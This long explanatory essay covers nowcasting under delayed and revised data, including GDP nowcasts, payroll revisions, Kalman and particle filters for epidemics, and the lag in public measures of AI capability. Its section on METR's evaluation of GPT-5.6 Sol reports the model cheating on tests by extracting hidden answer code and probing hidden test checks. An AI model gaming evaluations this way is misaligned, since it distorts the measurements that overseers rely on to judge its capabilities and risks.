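GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, follows the official accounts more closely. It forecasts 13 components that together make up GDP and adds up their contributions, according to slides from AUBER (2019), an association of university research centres.

For each component of GDP, a "bridge equation" uses monthly data to forecast the quarterly figure, for example using retail sales to forecast consumer spending. This works poorly for components with few monthly data, such as investment in software and research. To address this, TABE's *The Atlanta Feds GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021) describes a second forecast based only on past quarterly figures. GDPNow averages the two forecasts, with weights based on their past accuracy, and the bridge equation generally gets more weight as monthly data come in.

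Between 2 and 6 March 2026, new data lowered forecast growth in consumer spending from 2.8% to 1.8% and in private investment from 7.9% to 6.8% (investingLive, 2026). Consumer spending is about 68% of American GDP and private investment about 18%, so these changes should lower GDP growth by roughly 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points. The nowcast of GDP growth fell by 0.9 points, from 3.0% to 2.1%.

Users of GDPNow can see which part of the economy moved the total, but one badly measured part can distort the whole estimate. For the first quarter of 2025, the Atlanta Fed's nowcast peaked at 3.9% on 3 February and fell to −3.7% on 1 April. Trade accounted for more than half of the fall, with its contribution going from −0.4 to −4.8 points as imports surged. Better retail sales added 0.4 points in mid-April, and the last nowcast, on 29 April, was −2.7%. The first official estimate, a day later, was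 −0.3%. Many of the imports were gold bars, which the monthly trade figures include but GDP mostly leaves out.

### How accurate are the nowcasts?

That error of 2.4 points was unusually large. The Atlanta Fed reports that from 2011 to 2022, GDPNow's final nowcasts missed the first official estimate by 0.82 points on average. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 1.22 points. So a final nowcast of 2% is good evidence against a deep recession, but economists can't reliably use it to tell ordinary growth from a mild slowdown.

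Nowcasts generally improve as the quarter goes on. Even in the unusual first quarter of 2025, GDPNow's error shrank, from 4.2 percentage points too high 12 weeks before publication to 3.4 points too low four weeks before and 2.4 points too low the day before. The final error was still large, and one quarter can't show how fast accuracy normally improves.

A simple benchmark is to predict average growth every quarter. A factor model developed at the New York Fed did no better than this in expansions, but in recessions it cut the mean squared error by about 90%, which makes the typical error about a third as large. A model can therefore do no better than the benchmark for years and still be useful in the few quarters when growth is far from average. Because recessions are rare, the evidence for the improvement comes from few cases.

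### Late returns in the American jobs figures

The monthly count of jobs on American payrolls is one of the most closely watched inputs to these models, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises it repeatedly. Every month, BLS surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which account for about 26% of payroll jobs. It revises each month's figure in each of the next two months to include late responses and an updated adjustment for seasonal patterns such as holiday hiring.

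| Change in jobs | First figure | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | +29,000 | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October 2026 | +165,000 | +144,000 | |
| November 2026 | −6,000 | | |

The table has the same shape as an epidemiologist's reporting triangle, but late returns can lower a jobs figure as well as raise it, because BLS uses the survey to estimate growth rather than adding up the jobs reported so far. September's figure first doubled and then fell almost to zero. The table's figures are from the November edition of BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026) and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

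The loss of 6,000 jobs in November could easily be revised to a gain. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) puts the average revision between the first and third figures in 2025 at 53,000 in either direction. Even the third figure comes from a sample, and BLS considers a monthly change statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more.

Decker found that revisions to private payrolls between the first and third estimates had more than doubled, from an average of 0.028% of employment in 2015–2019 to 0.065% in 2020–2025. From 2021 to 2024, about two-thirds of the revisions came from new seasonal adjustments. In 2025, seasonal adjustments accounted for less than 10%, and most of the rest came from late survey responses. Businesses that had agreed to take part still replied eventually, but fewer replied in time for the first estimate.

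Revisions have also been mostly downward. Alegre (2026), in *BLS Has Revised Monthly Job Gains Lower*, counted cuts in 16 of 20 months since the start of 2025, for a total of about 822,000 jobs. Unusual Whales' *Jobs reports revised down in 16 of 20 months, erasing 793,000 jobs* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives a slightly lower total, which averages nearly 40,000 a month. Subtracting 40,000 from each new figure can still make an estimate worse. In October 2026, this would have lowered the latest figure for August from 133,000 to 93,000, but a month later BLS raised it to 186,000.

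### Benchmarking to tax records

Some businesses never reply to the survey, and a new business can't enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee, so waiting for late returns leaves both out. BLS therefore uses a model to estimate the net effect of openings and closures. In 2025 that model accounted for more than 70% of the private job gains that BLS first published.

Once a year, in a process called benchmarking, BLS replaces its survey-based estimate of March employment with a nearly complete count, mostly from the unemployment insurance tax records that almost all employers have to file. According to BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), the count lowered the March 2025 estimate by 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% in either direction over the previous ten years. The previous year's count lowered the March 2024 estimate by 598,000,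 or by 589,000 after seasonal adjustment according to BLS (2025).

The February edition of BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) contains two other revisions that are easy to confuse. It lowered seasonally adjusted employment for December 2025 by 1,029,000, but it lowered job growth during 2025 by only 403,000, from 584,000 to 181,000. The earlier estimates had already overstated employment by the other 626,000 at the end of 2024. A headline about a million fewer jobs is therefore correct for the level of employment but greatly overstates the revision to 2025 growth.

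Benchmarking corrects the March level but doesn't show when the survey's errors occurred. BLS spreads the correction evenly over the preceding year, so an overcount of 862,000 jobs takes about 72,000 off each month's change before seasonal adjustment. If the whole error had arisen in one month, the revised series would show a year of slightly weaker growth. Decker points out that the survey's monthly ups and downs largely stay in the data permanently.

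In the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, the model of business openings and closures caused 82% of the survey's error on average. In 2025 it caused only 14%. Most of the 2025 error therefore came from businesses that did not reply and had different job growth from those that did, or from replies that did not match the tax records. BLS could collect every late return from its current participants and still have this problem.

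Revisions have also become political. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner in August 2025 after a report lowered earlier estimates of job gains, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. The benchmark revision six months later again lowered the figures for every month from January to September 2025, so the earlier revisions were probably not too large.

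### Policy with the data of the day

A benchmark revision changed the official estimate for January 2025 from a gain of 111,000 jobs to a loss of 48,000. An economist who tests a forecasting model on the revised series gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

Croushore and Stark (1999), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly vintages of the main American series to make fair tests possible. They then repeated well-known studies with different vintages to see whether the results held. The Philadelphia Fed hosts the archive as the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*.

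Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, applied the same idea to interest rates in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001). The Taylor rule is a simple formula for the rate a central bank should set:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which GDP exceeds what the economy can sustain. If inflation is 3% and the data available at the time show output 2% below its sustainable level, the Taylor rule recommends an interest rate of 4.5%. If later revisions show that there was no gap, the recommendation becomes 5.5%. Orphanides found that the rule's recommendations differed considerably between the data available at the time and the revised data. Historians who judge a central bank by revised figures can therefore blame it for not acting on data it didn't have.

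The Atlanta Fed has kept the real-time forecasts from its GDPNow model since August 2011, so critics can check what the model showed on a given day. It does not adjust the forecasts by judgement or change the code for a quarter once it has begun forecasting that quarter. Statistical agencies also announce their release dates in advance, so a modeller can work out what was known on any date and forecast each figure before it appears.

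### Which figure counts as final?

Forecasters also need to agree on which estimate of GDP to judge their forecasts against. GDPNow's published errors are measured against the first official estimate, which is available within weeks. But a model could predict that estimate perfectly and still be wrong about the economy, because the estimate is later revised. Since 2004, annual revisions have changed the level of GDP by 0.7% on average, compared with 0.3% for private payrolls.

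The tax records behind the payroll benchmark have errors too. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) describes the revision as the difference between two independent counts, "each subject to their own sources of error". The 2025 release put the March 2025 revision at 911,000 jobs, and BLS reduced that figure by 49,000 within five months. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is only −79,000, but it combines a cut of 178,000 private jobs with an increase of 99,000 government jobs. The final figure is due in February 2027.

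A series that is never revised isn't necessarily more accurate. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, and no fuller count exists to check it against. There is no rate for October 2025 because BLS did not collect the household data during a government shutdown.

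## What mathematics do these methods share?

The factor model behind GDP nowcasts is a state-space model, which has one equation for how a hidden state changes and another for how that state produces observations. Engineers use such models to track ships and spacecraft from imprecise readings, and epidemiologists use them to estimate infections from reported cases. The hidden state can also be the true value of a bank's assets, observed through its accounts, or an AI system's ability, observed through its test scores.

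### Two equations

In the simplest case the hidden state is a single number, x, such as this week's infections, and the indicator is another number, y, such as a survey's estimate of them:

transition: x(t) = a × x(t − 1) + w(t)

observation: y(t) = h × x(t) + v(t)

The factor a is the expected growth from one week to the next, and w is the random change that this growth does not explain. The factor h converts the state into the indicator, so it is 1 for a survey that estimates all infections and 0.5 for a case count that includes half of them. The term v is the measurement error. Both w and v average zero, and their variances determine how far a new figure should move the estimate.

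Analysts usually have to estimate these factors and variances from the same data, often with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Wilsens and colleagues apply it to the reporting triangle. They fill the empty cells with the expected number of late reports, re-estimate the number of events and the delays as if the triangle were complete, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

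### One step of the Kalman filter

Suppose last week's estimate was 100 infections with a variance of 400, so it was typically off by about 20. Infections are growing by 10% a week, and random changes add a variance of 100. Before any new data arrive, the prediction for this week is:

predicted level = 1.1 × 100 = 110

predicted variance = 1.1² × 400 + 100 = 584

A survey now puts this week's infections at 140, and the variance of its error is also 584. As in a GDP nowcast, the Kalman filter multiplies the surprise by a weight, here the prediction's share of the total variance:

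weight = 584 / (584 + 584) = 0.5

new estimate = 110 + 0.5 × (140 − 110) = 125

new variance = (1 − 0.5) × 584 = 292

If the survey's variance had been nine times as large, its weight would have been 0.1 and the new estimate 113. Without a survey that week, the estimate would have stayed at 110 with a variance of 584, and the next prediction would have been even more uncertain. With a survey every week, the variance eventually settles at about 229. It never reaches zero, because infections keep changing.

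If both equations are linear, the errors are normally distributed, and the analyst knows the variances, no other method gives a lower average squared error from the same data.

### Hindsight and late reports

Filtering means estimating the present from the data so far. Smoothing means estimating the past with the help of later data. The survey result of 140 also suggests that last week's infections were higher than 100:

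smoothed estimate = 100 + (1.1 × 400 / 584) × (125 − 110) = 111

Smoothing reduces the variance of last week's estimate from 400 to 234, so a smoothed chart makes an epidemic look clearer than it did at the time.

To handle delays, analysts include past values in the state. If reports describe last week's infections, the state holds two numbers, one for this week and one for last week. At each weekly step, the current number becomes last week's, and the transition equation gives a new current one. Suppose the estimates are 110 for this week and 100 for last week, and a late report with a variance of 400 puts last week's infections at 130. The filter raises last week's estimate to 115 and, because growth links the two weeks, raises this week's to 126.5.

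When delays are longer, the state must include more past values. If half of infections enter the data after one week and half after two, the observation equation is y(t) = 0.5 × x(t − 1) + 0.5 × x(t − 2) + v(t). Deconvolution reverses this spreading of infections over later weeks. Goldwasser and colleagues use this kind of observation equation, with Poisson noise around the expected number of reports.

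The state can also include the time since an event. Health agencies record when people recover or get vaccinated, but not when their immunity fades. *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* (Ouabo Kamkumo, Mbouandi Njiasse and Wunderlich, 2025) therefore divides immune people into a chain of groups by time since recovery or vaccination, so that the filter can use the recorded dates.

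### Particle filters

Most epidemic models are not linear, because new infections depend on the number of infectious people multiplied by the number still susceptible. The extended Kalman filter approximates such a model with a straight line near the current estimate. Ouabo Kamkumo and colleagues tested one on simulated COVID-19 data, and it soon tracked undetected infections closely even from a poor starting guess. But Colaneri, Damian and Frey (2025), in *A filtering approach for statistical inference in a stochastic SIR model*, caution that the approximation works well only when the model's curvature is small.

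A particle filter avoids the straight-line approximation by using many guesses at the complete state, called particles. It moves each particle forward in time with its own random changes, then weights it by the probability that it would have produced the observed data. Next, it draws a new set of particles, copying the likely ones and dropping most of the unlikely ones. *Real-Time Epidemiology and Acute Care Need Monitoring and Forecasting for COVID-19* compares this to "survival of the fittest" among hypotheses.

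Suppose three particles represent 100, 200 and 300 infections, laboratories detect 10% of infections, and 20 cases are reported. The particles imply 10, 20 and 30 reports on average. Under a Poisson distribution, the chances of exactly 20 reports are 0.2%, 8.9% and 1.3%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives weights of about 2%, 85% and 13%, and the weighted average is 211 infections. A real filter uses hundreds or thousands of particles. The size of the weights before rescaling also indicates how well the whole model fits the data, and *Estimation and prediction for a mechanistic model of measles transmission* uses this to choose the model's parameters.

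Colaneri and colleagues applied a particle filter to Austrian COVID-19 cases from May 2020 to June 2022. It estimated the hidden number of infectious people and a transmission rate that changed from day to day. Its estimates of the reproduction number followed the official ones, with sharper spikes. The case counts were not enough to estimate the chance of detection, so the researchers assumed that each infectious person had a 10% chance of testing positive each day. They also assumed that undetected people stay infectious for ten days on average, so about half of all infections in their model are eventually detected. If the daily chance were 5%, a third would be detected, and the same number of reported cases would imply 50% more infections.

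*Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of infections that went undocumented. It used an ensemble Kalman filter, a relative of the particle filter that shifts every simulated epidemic towards the data instead of copying some and dropping others. The model covered 375 Chinese cities, linked by travel data from mobile phones. For 10 to 23 January 2020, the paper estimated that 14% of infections were documented (95% interval 10% to 18%), and that an undocumented infection was 55% as contagious as a documented one. Data from many connected cities helped separate these two quantities. Infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan independently supported the estimate.

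Particle filters can also use late reports if each particle keeps its recent history. In *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection* (2025), Rosato, Murphy and colleagues simulated epidemics with one stream of prompt daily data and another that arrived three days late. Each day, their filter estimated the probability that an outbreak was under way. In simulations with one outbreak, the mean squared error was 0.049 when the filter ignored late reports, 0.027 when it could revise the last three days, and 0.011 when it could revise the last seven. These gains may be smaller in practice, because the filter used the same model that generated the data. The researchers also did not compare their method with simpler ones that make some use of late reports.

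### Epidemics, banks and the economy compared

| | Epidemic | Bank | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | New infections, including undetected ones | What the assets are worth now | The common factor behind output, jobs and sales |
| Transition | Infected people infect others | Interest rates, rents and defaults change asset values | This month's factor depends on last month's |
| Observation | Cases, deaths, wastewater | Book values, missed payments, share prices | Business surveys, payrolls, retail sales |
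| Delay | Days or weeks for COVID-19, years for AIDS | Until a rule or a sale forces the bank to show a loss | Weeks until publication, years until full revision |
| Eventual check | Final counts, random surveys | Loan inspection, sale, repayment or default | Tax records, annual surveys |

The bank methods fit the shared mathematics least well. Merton's method infers a bank's asset value at one moment from its share price and volatility, without tracking the value over time. Duffie and Lando's model is closer to a filter, since its lenders update their beliefs about a changing asset value from noisy accounts. Later evidence is also a weaker check on estimates for banks, because a loan's sale price this year does not prove what the loan was worth last year.

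A stress test runs the transition equation forward under a chosen shock and takes in no new observations, so it is not a filter. Starting from the estimate of 125 infections, 10% growth gives a forecast of 137.5 for next week. A scenario in which a new variant raises growth to 50% gives 187.5. If the variant never arrives and infections turn out to be 140, the forecast was good, but the result does not show that the scenario was wrong. A bad starting estimate affects both. If the true level this week is 150, the scenario should have given 225.

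Memon and colleagues include government measures in the transition equation, so that the epidemic's next state depends on both its current state and those measures. Starting from September 2022, they simulated six weeks in all 50 American states under measures proposed by a language model. Hospitalisations fell by 46.5% in the simulation, compared with 37.1% in reality. Nobody can check the 46.5% figure against later data, because the states did not adopt that set of measures.

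### Different states, identical data

A hidden state is observable if different values of it would produce different data. If two values would produce the same data, no algorithm can distinguish them. For example, 100 reported cases could be 10% of 1,000 infections or 20% of 500.

More weeks of reports do not necessarily help. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, studied a standard model that divides people into susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed. If the detected share and the model's transmission coefficient both double while the number of people in every group halves, the reports stay the same forever. The reproduction number R is nevertheless observable. When infections grow at a constant rate r, their formula for it reduces to:

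R = (1 + r × average exposed period) × (1 + r × average infectious period)

The detected share does not appear in the formula. If people are exposed for 3.3 days and infectious for 10, and infections double every week, R is about 2.6.

Exchanging the two periods leaves R unchanged and can also leave the whole curve of infectious people unchanged. In the paper's example, 70% of people start out susceptible, but with the periods exchanged, the same curve requires 210% to be susceptible. A standard fitting program, started from a million different guesses, reached this impossible solution about 80% of the time because the solution matched the data perfectly. Anyone who knows the size of the population can reject it. But if the exposed period is the longer of the two, the false solution can look reasonable.

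*Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Massonis, Banga and Villaverde, 2020) checked 255 versions of 36 published model structures. The number of susceptible people was unobservable in roughly a third of the versions, and the number of recovered people was almost never observable unless it was measured directly.

One model in their study used data only on people in quarantine or isolation, which left the number of susceptible people unobservable. Counting symptomatic infections as well made that number observable, and so did removing asymptomatic people from the model. The first remedy is better because it adds information. The second assumes that there are no asymptomatic infections, and if there are in fact many, the model will give a definite but wrong answer.

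Random fluctuations in case counts can sometimes reveal underreporting, but this also takes a strong assumption. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, analyse a model in which each case causes φ new cases in the next period on average, others arrive from outside, and chance follows a Poisson distribution. Suppose φ is 0.8, there are 25 cases per period on average, and 40% of them are reported. By their formulas, the correlation between one period's reports and the next is only 0.52, so an analyst who ignores underreporting will estimate φ at 0.52. Dividing every count by 0.4 restores the average of 25 but leaves the correlation at 0.52. (In an epidemic that is clearly growing or shrinking, the trend reveals more than these fluctuations do, and the error is smaller.)

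The reports in this example have a variance of about 17. Complete counts with the same average and correlation would have a variance of about 14, so enough data would show that cases were missing. But a few people infecting many others would also raise the variance. Slater and Bebeziqi acknowledge that the reporting rate can become impossible to identify once the model allows for this extra variation.

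A quantity that is observable in principle may still be impossible to estimate in practice. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that whether it can be estimated depends on how often and how accurately people report symptoms and contacts.

### What breaks the model

The equations may stop being true. On 20 December 2021, shortly before Omicron's wave in Austria, Colaneri and colleagues' median forecast was 1,316 daily cases two weeks later. The actual figure was 4,736, above the forecast's 90th percentile. By 17 January the filter had partly adapted, and the actual figure two weeks later fell between the forecast's median and 75th percentile.

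The observation equation can change as well. Li and colleagues estimated that the documented share of infections in China rose from 14% to 65% after 23 January 2020, when travel restrictions began and testing became easier. An analyst who still assumed 14% would have overestimated infections more than fourfold.

A Kalman filter with fixed variances does not report more uncertainty when this happens. If the survey result in the worked example had been 250 infections instead of 140, the new estimate would have been 180, with the same variance of 292. A result 140 above the prediction is about four standard deviations away, which strongly suggests that the model is wrong. The variance does not reflect such surprises, so analysts have to watch for them separately. They can also include the regime in the hidden state, as Rosato and colleagues do, although the filter can then switch only between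 the regimes they have included. In Rosato and colleagues' filter, a quiet period has a 0.1% chance each day of turning into an outbreak, during which the transmission rate doubles.

Errors shared by several indicators make an estimate look too certain. Suppose the worked example has ten surveys, each with an error variance of 584. If their errors are independent, the final estimate is typically off by about 7. Now suppose that half of each survey's error variance has a common cause, for example because the same kinds of people refuse to take part in all ten. A filter that assumes independence still gives a typical error of 7, but the actual typical error is about 16. Its 95% interval contains the truth only about 61% of the time. Even with correct weights, no number of such surveys could bring the typical error below about 14. Similarly, a bank's shares and credit default swaps can be mispriced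 together if both groups of traders rely on the same accounts.

People and institutions may also change what they report because of how the figures are used. Suppose a bank reports 80% of its bad loans, then cuts this to 60% once supervisors start using the reported total to set its capital requirement. Reported bad loans fall by a quarter, just as they would if a quarter of the bad loans had recovered. To tell these two cases apart, supervisors would need evidence the bank does not control, such as their own inspection of the loan files. In epidemic nowcasting, Memon and colleagues allow for such changes by making observations depend on policy as well as on the hidden state, but they acknowledge that true infections remain hard to separate from changes in behaviour and reporting.

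## How far do public measures trail what AI systems can do?

For AI, the hidden state is what the best existing systems can do, including systems that their developers have not released. The main indicator is their scores on tests. By the time a score reaches the public, the developer may already have a better system. Scores can also be too low because a test misses an ability, or too high because a system passes by using a trick, and more results from the same kind of test do not correct those errors.

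### From training to a published score

The most widely watched measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes it mainly for a probability of 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

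The delay begins inside the company, where abilities develop gradually during training and so have no exact date. Outsiders also seldom learn when staff began to use a new system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charted some unreleased models, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader of that chart noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by about three weeks of progress. This is one person's reading, and it does not show how long Anthropic uses a model before releasing it.

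Testing takes time too. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a system, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first set up access and work on elicitation, which means getting the system to show its full ability. They choose a scaffold, the software that gives the system its tools and manages its steps, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they start about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. The runs could finish in a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious successes.

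Publication can come much later:

| System | Earlier date | Added to METR's chart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated in March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Released 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 11 weeks |

Some systems never get a score. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were public but had no published horizon. Mythos Preview was the last system on METR's chart at that time, and the next major update came on 20 November, more than six months later. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

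That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of the horizon at 3.6 months. At that rate, a figure that is four months old is too low by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, just as late figures understate a growing epidemic. If the latest public score is 10 hours and describes a system that was the best in existence four months ago, the best system today probably has a horizon of about 22 hours. Anyone who relied on the May chart until the November update would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about 3.5.

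The correction assumes a known, stable doubling time, but the doubling time has not been stable. METR (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a four-month lag would understate horizons by a factor of only 1.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher now at METR, describes how this instability can affect a forecast. When the researcher made forecasts for 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher already felt that the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, was 14.5 hours.

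### How METR fits a time horizon

METR needs to know how long each task takes people and how often each AI system completes it. To get the human times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two. If t is a task's human time, h the system's 50% horizon and β a slope, the formula is equivalent to:

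odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The odds on a one-hour task are then 2 to 1, so the system succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. If β were 0.6, success would fall more slowly as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

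METR chooses the h and β that make each system's successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family does not dominate. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each one.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

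### Too few long tasks

The method works best when a system solves some tasks and fails others around its horizon. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best systems failed. METR's suite had about 230 tasks, of which only 31 took humans eight hours or more and none took longer than 30. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

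Suppose, for example, that one system has a horizon of 100 hours and another 200 hours, both with a slope of 0.6, and that the longest tasks in the suite are ten 30-hour tasks. By the formula, the first system should solve 6.7 of them on average and the second 7.6. Chance typically changes each count by about 1.4, so the test could easily rank the 100-hour system above the 200-hour one.

Repeating attempts at a task helps less when the results are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A sixth attempt at a task therefore provides much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

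With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend on results that should not matter much. After correcting an error in its fitting method, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this record was better than the real one. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available cut the horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

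The human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The times for the tasks that appear longest are probably too high on average, and METR thinks correcting for this might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR had also erred in the other direction by ignoring people's failed attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply. Including those attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

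These errors affect the level much more than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate, just as missing a constant share of infections doesn't change an epidemic's estimated growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

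### One system, three horizons

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

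| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between the first and last rows equals more than 16 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The first could be too low, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The last is probably far too high, because finding an answer key shows skill at breaking into a test rather than at the task. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

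METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but if progress had suddenly accelerated, relying on the trend would have pulled the estimate back towards the old path, as smoothing does in a nowcast when there are few reports.

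### What a ceiling hides

Epidemiologists can use the usual reporting delay to estimate how many infections have yet to be reported, and those reports eventually arrive. When an AI system solves every task on a test, no late results will arrive to show how much more it can do. A system barely good enough for a perfect score gets the same score as a vastly better one, so multiplying it by a correction factor would make no sense, and repeating the test would give the same result.

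When a test becomes too easy, the only remedy is a harder one, which soon becomes too easy as well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that a test can compare systems only while they score between the bottom and the top, and that fast progress makes this period short. They propose combining many tests into one scale. The research group Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on their framework.

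Such indices use item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each system has a hidden ability, each test or task has a hidden difficulty, and a simple version relates them like this:

log odds of success = ability − difficulty

Suppose system A scores 50% on an easy test. System B scores 88% on the same test and 50% on a hard one, and system C scores 88% on the hard test. Odds of 88 to 12 have a natural logarithm of about 2, so B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

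B links the two tests only because it scores in the middle range on both. If B had scored 100% on the easy test, it could be 5 units above A or 50, and the distance between A and C would be unknown too. An index can therefore extend the range of measurement only if the next test comes into use before systems reach the maximum score on the current one.

### Indices as estimates of a hidden state

The November update also describes METR's own index, called MCI. Like a time horizon, an index is an estimate of a hidden ability, and it can change with the choice of statistical model.

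METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used.

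They then plotted the hidden abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its units are misleading. But nobody knows whether the near-straight line continues past 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly beyond that point, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall during rapid progress.

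The ECI avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. But its units have no everyday meaning, so a gain of ten points is harder to imagine than a five-hour task.

Agreement between several measures is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's two public data releases contain 170 and 228 tasks, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that they share 155 tasks, so the second release is not an independent replication of the first. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that several measures sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. If most tests use programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, they can all overstate progress in other areas.

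*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. It also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, whereas METR's own tests of alternative curves suggested they might be too short by up to half. The 80% figures are particularly fragile because METR fits only two numbers per system. Better results on hard tasks can even lower a system's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

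### Judgment and everyday work

The November update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two that required judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. In the other, systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train systems partly by rewarding correct answers. This is easier for code and mathematics than for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear.

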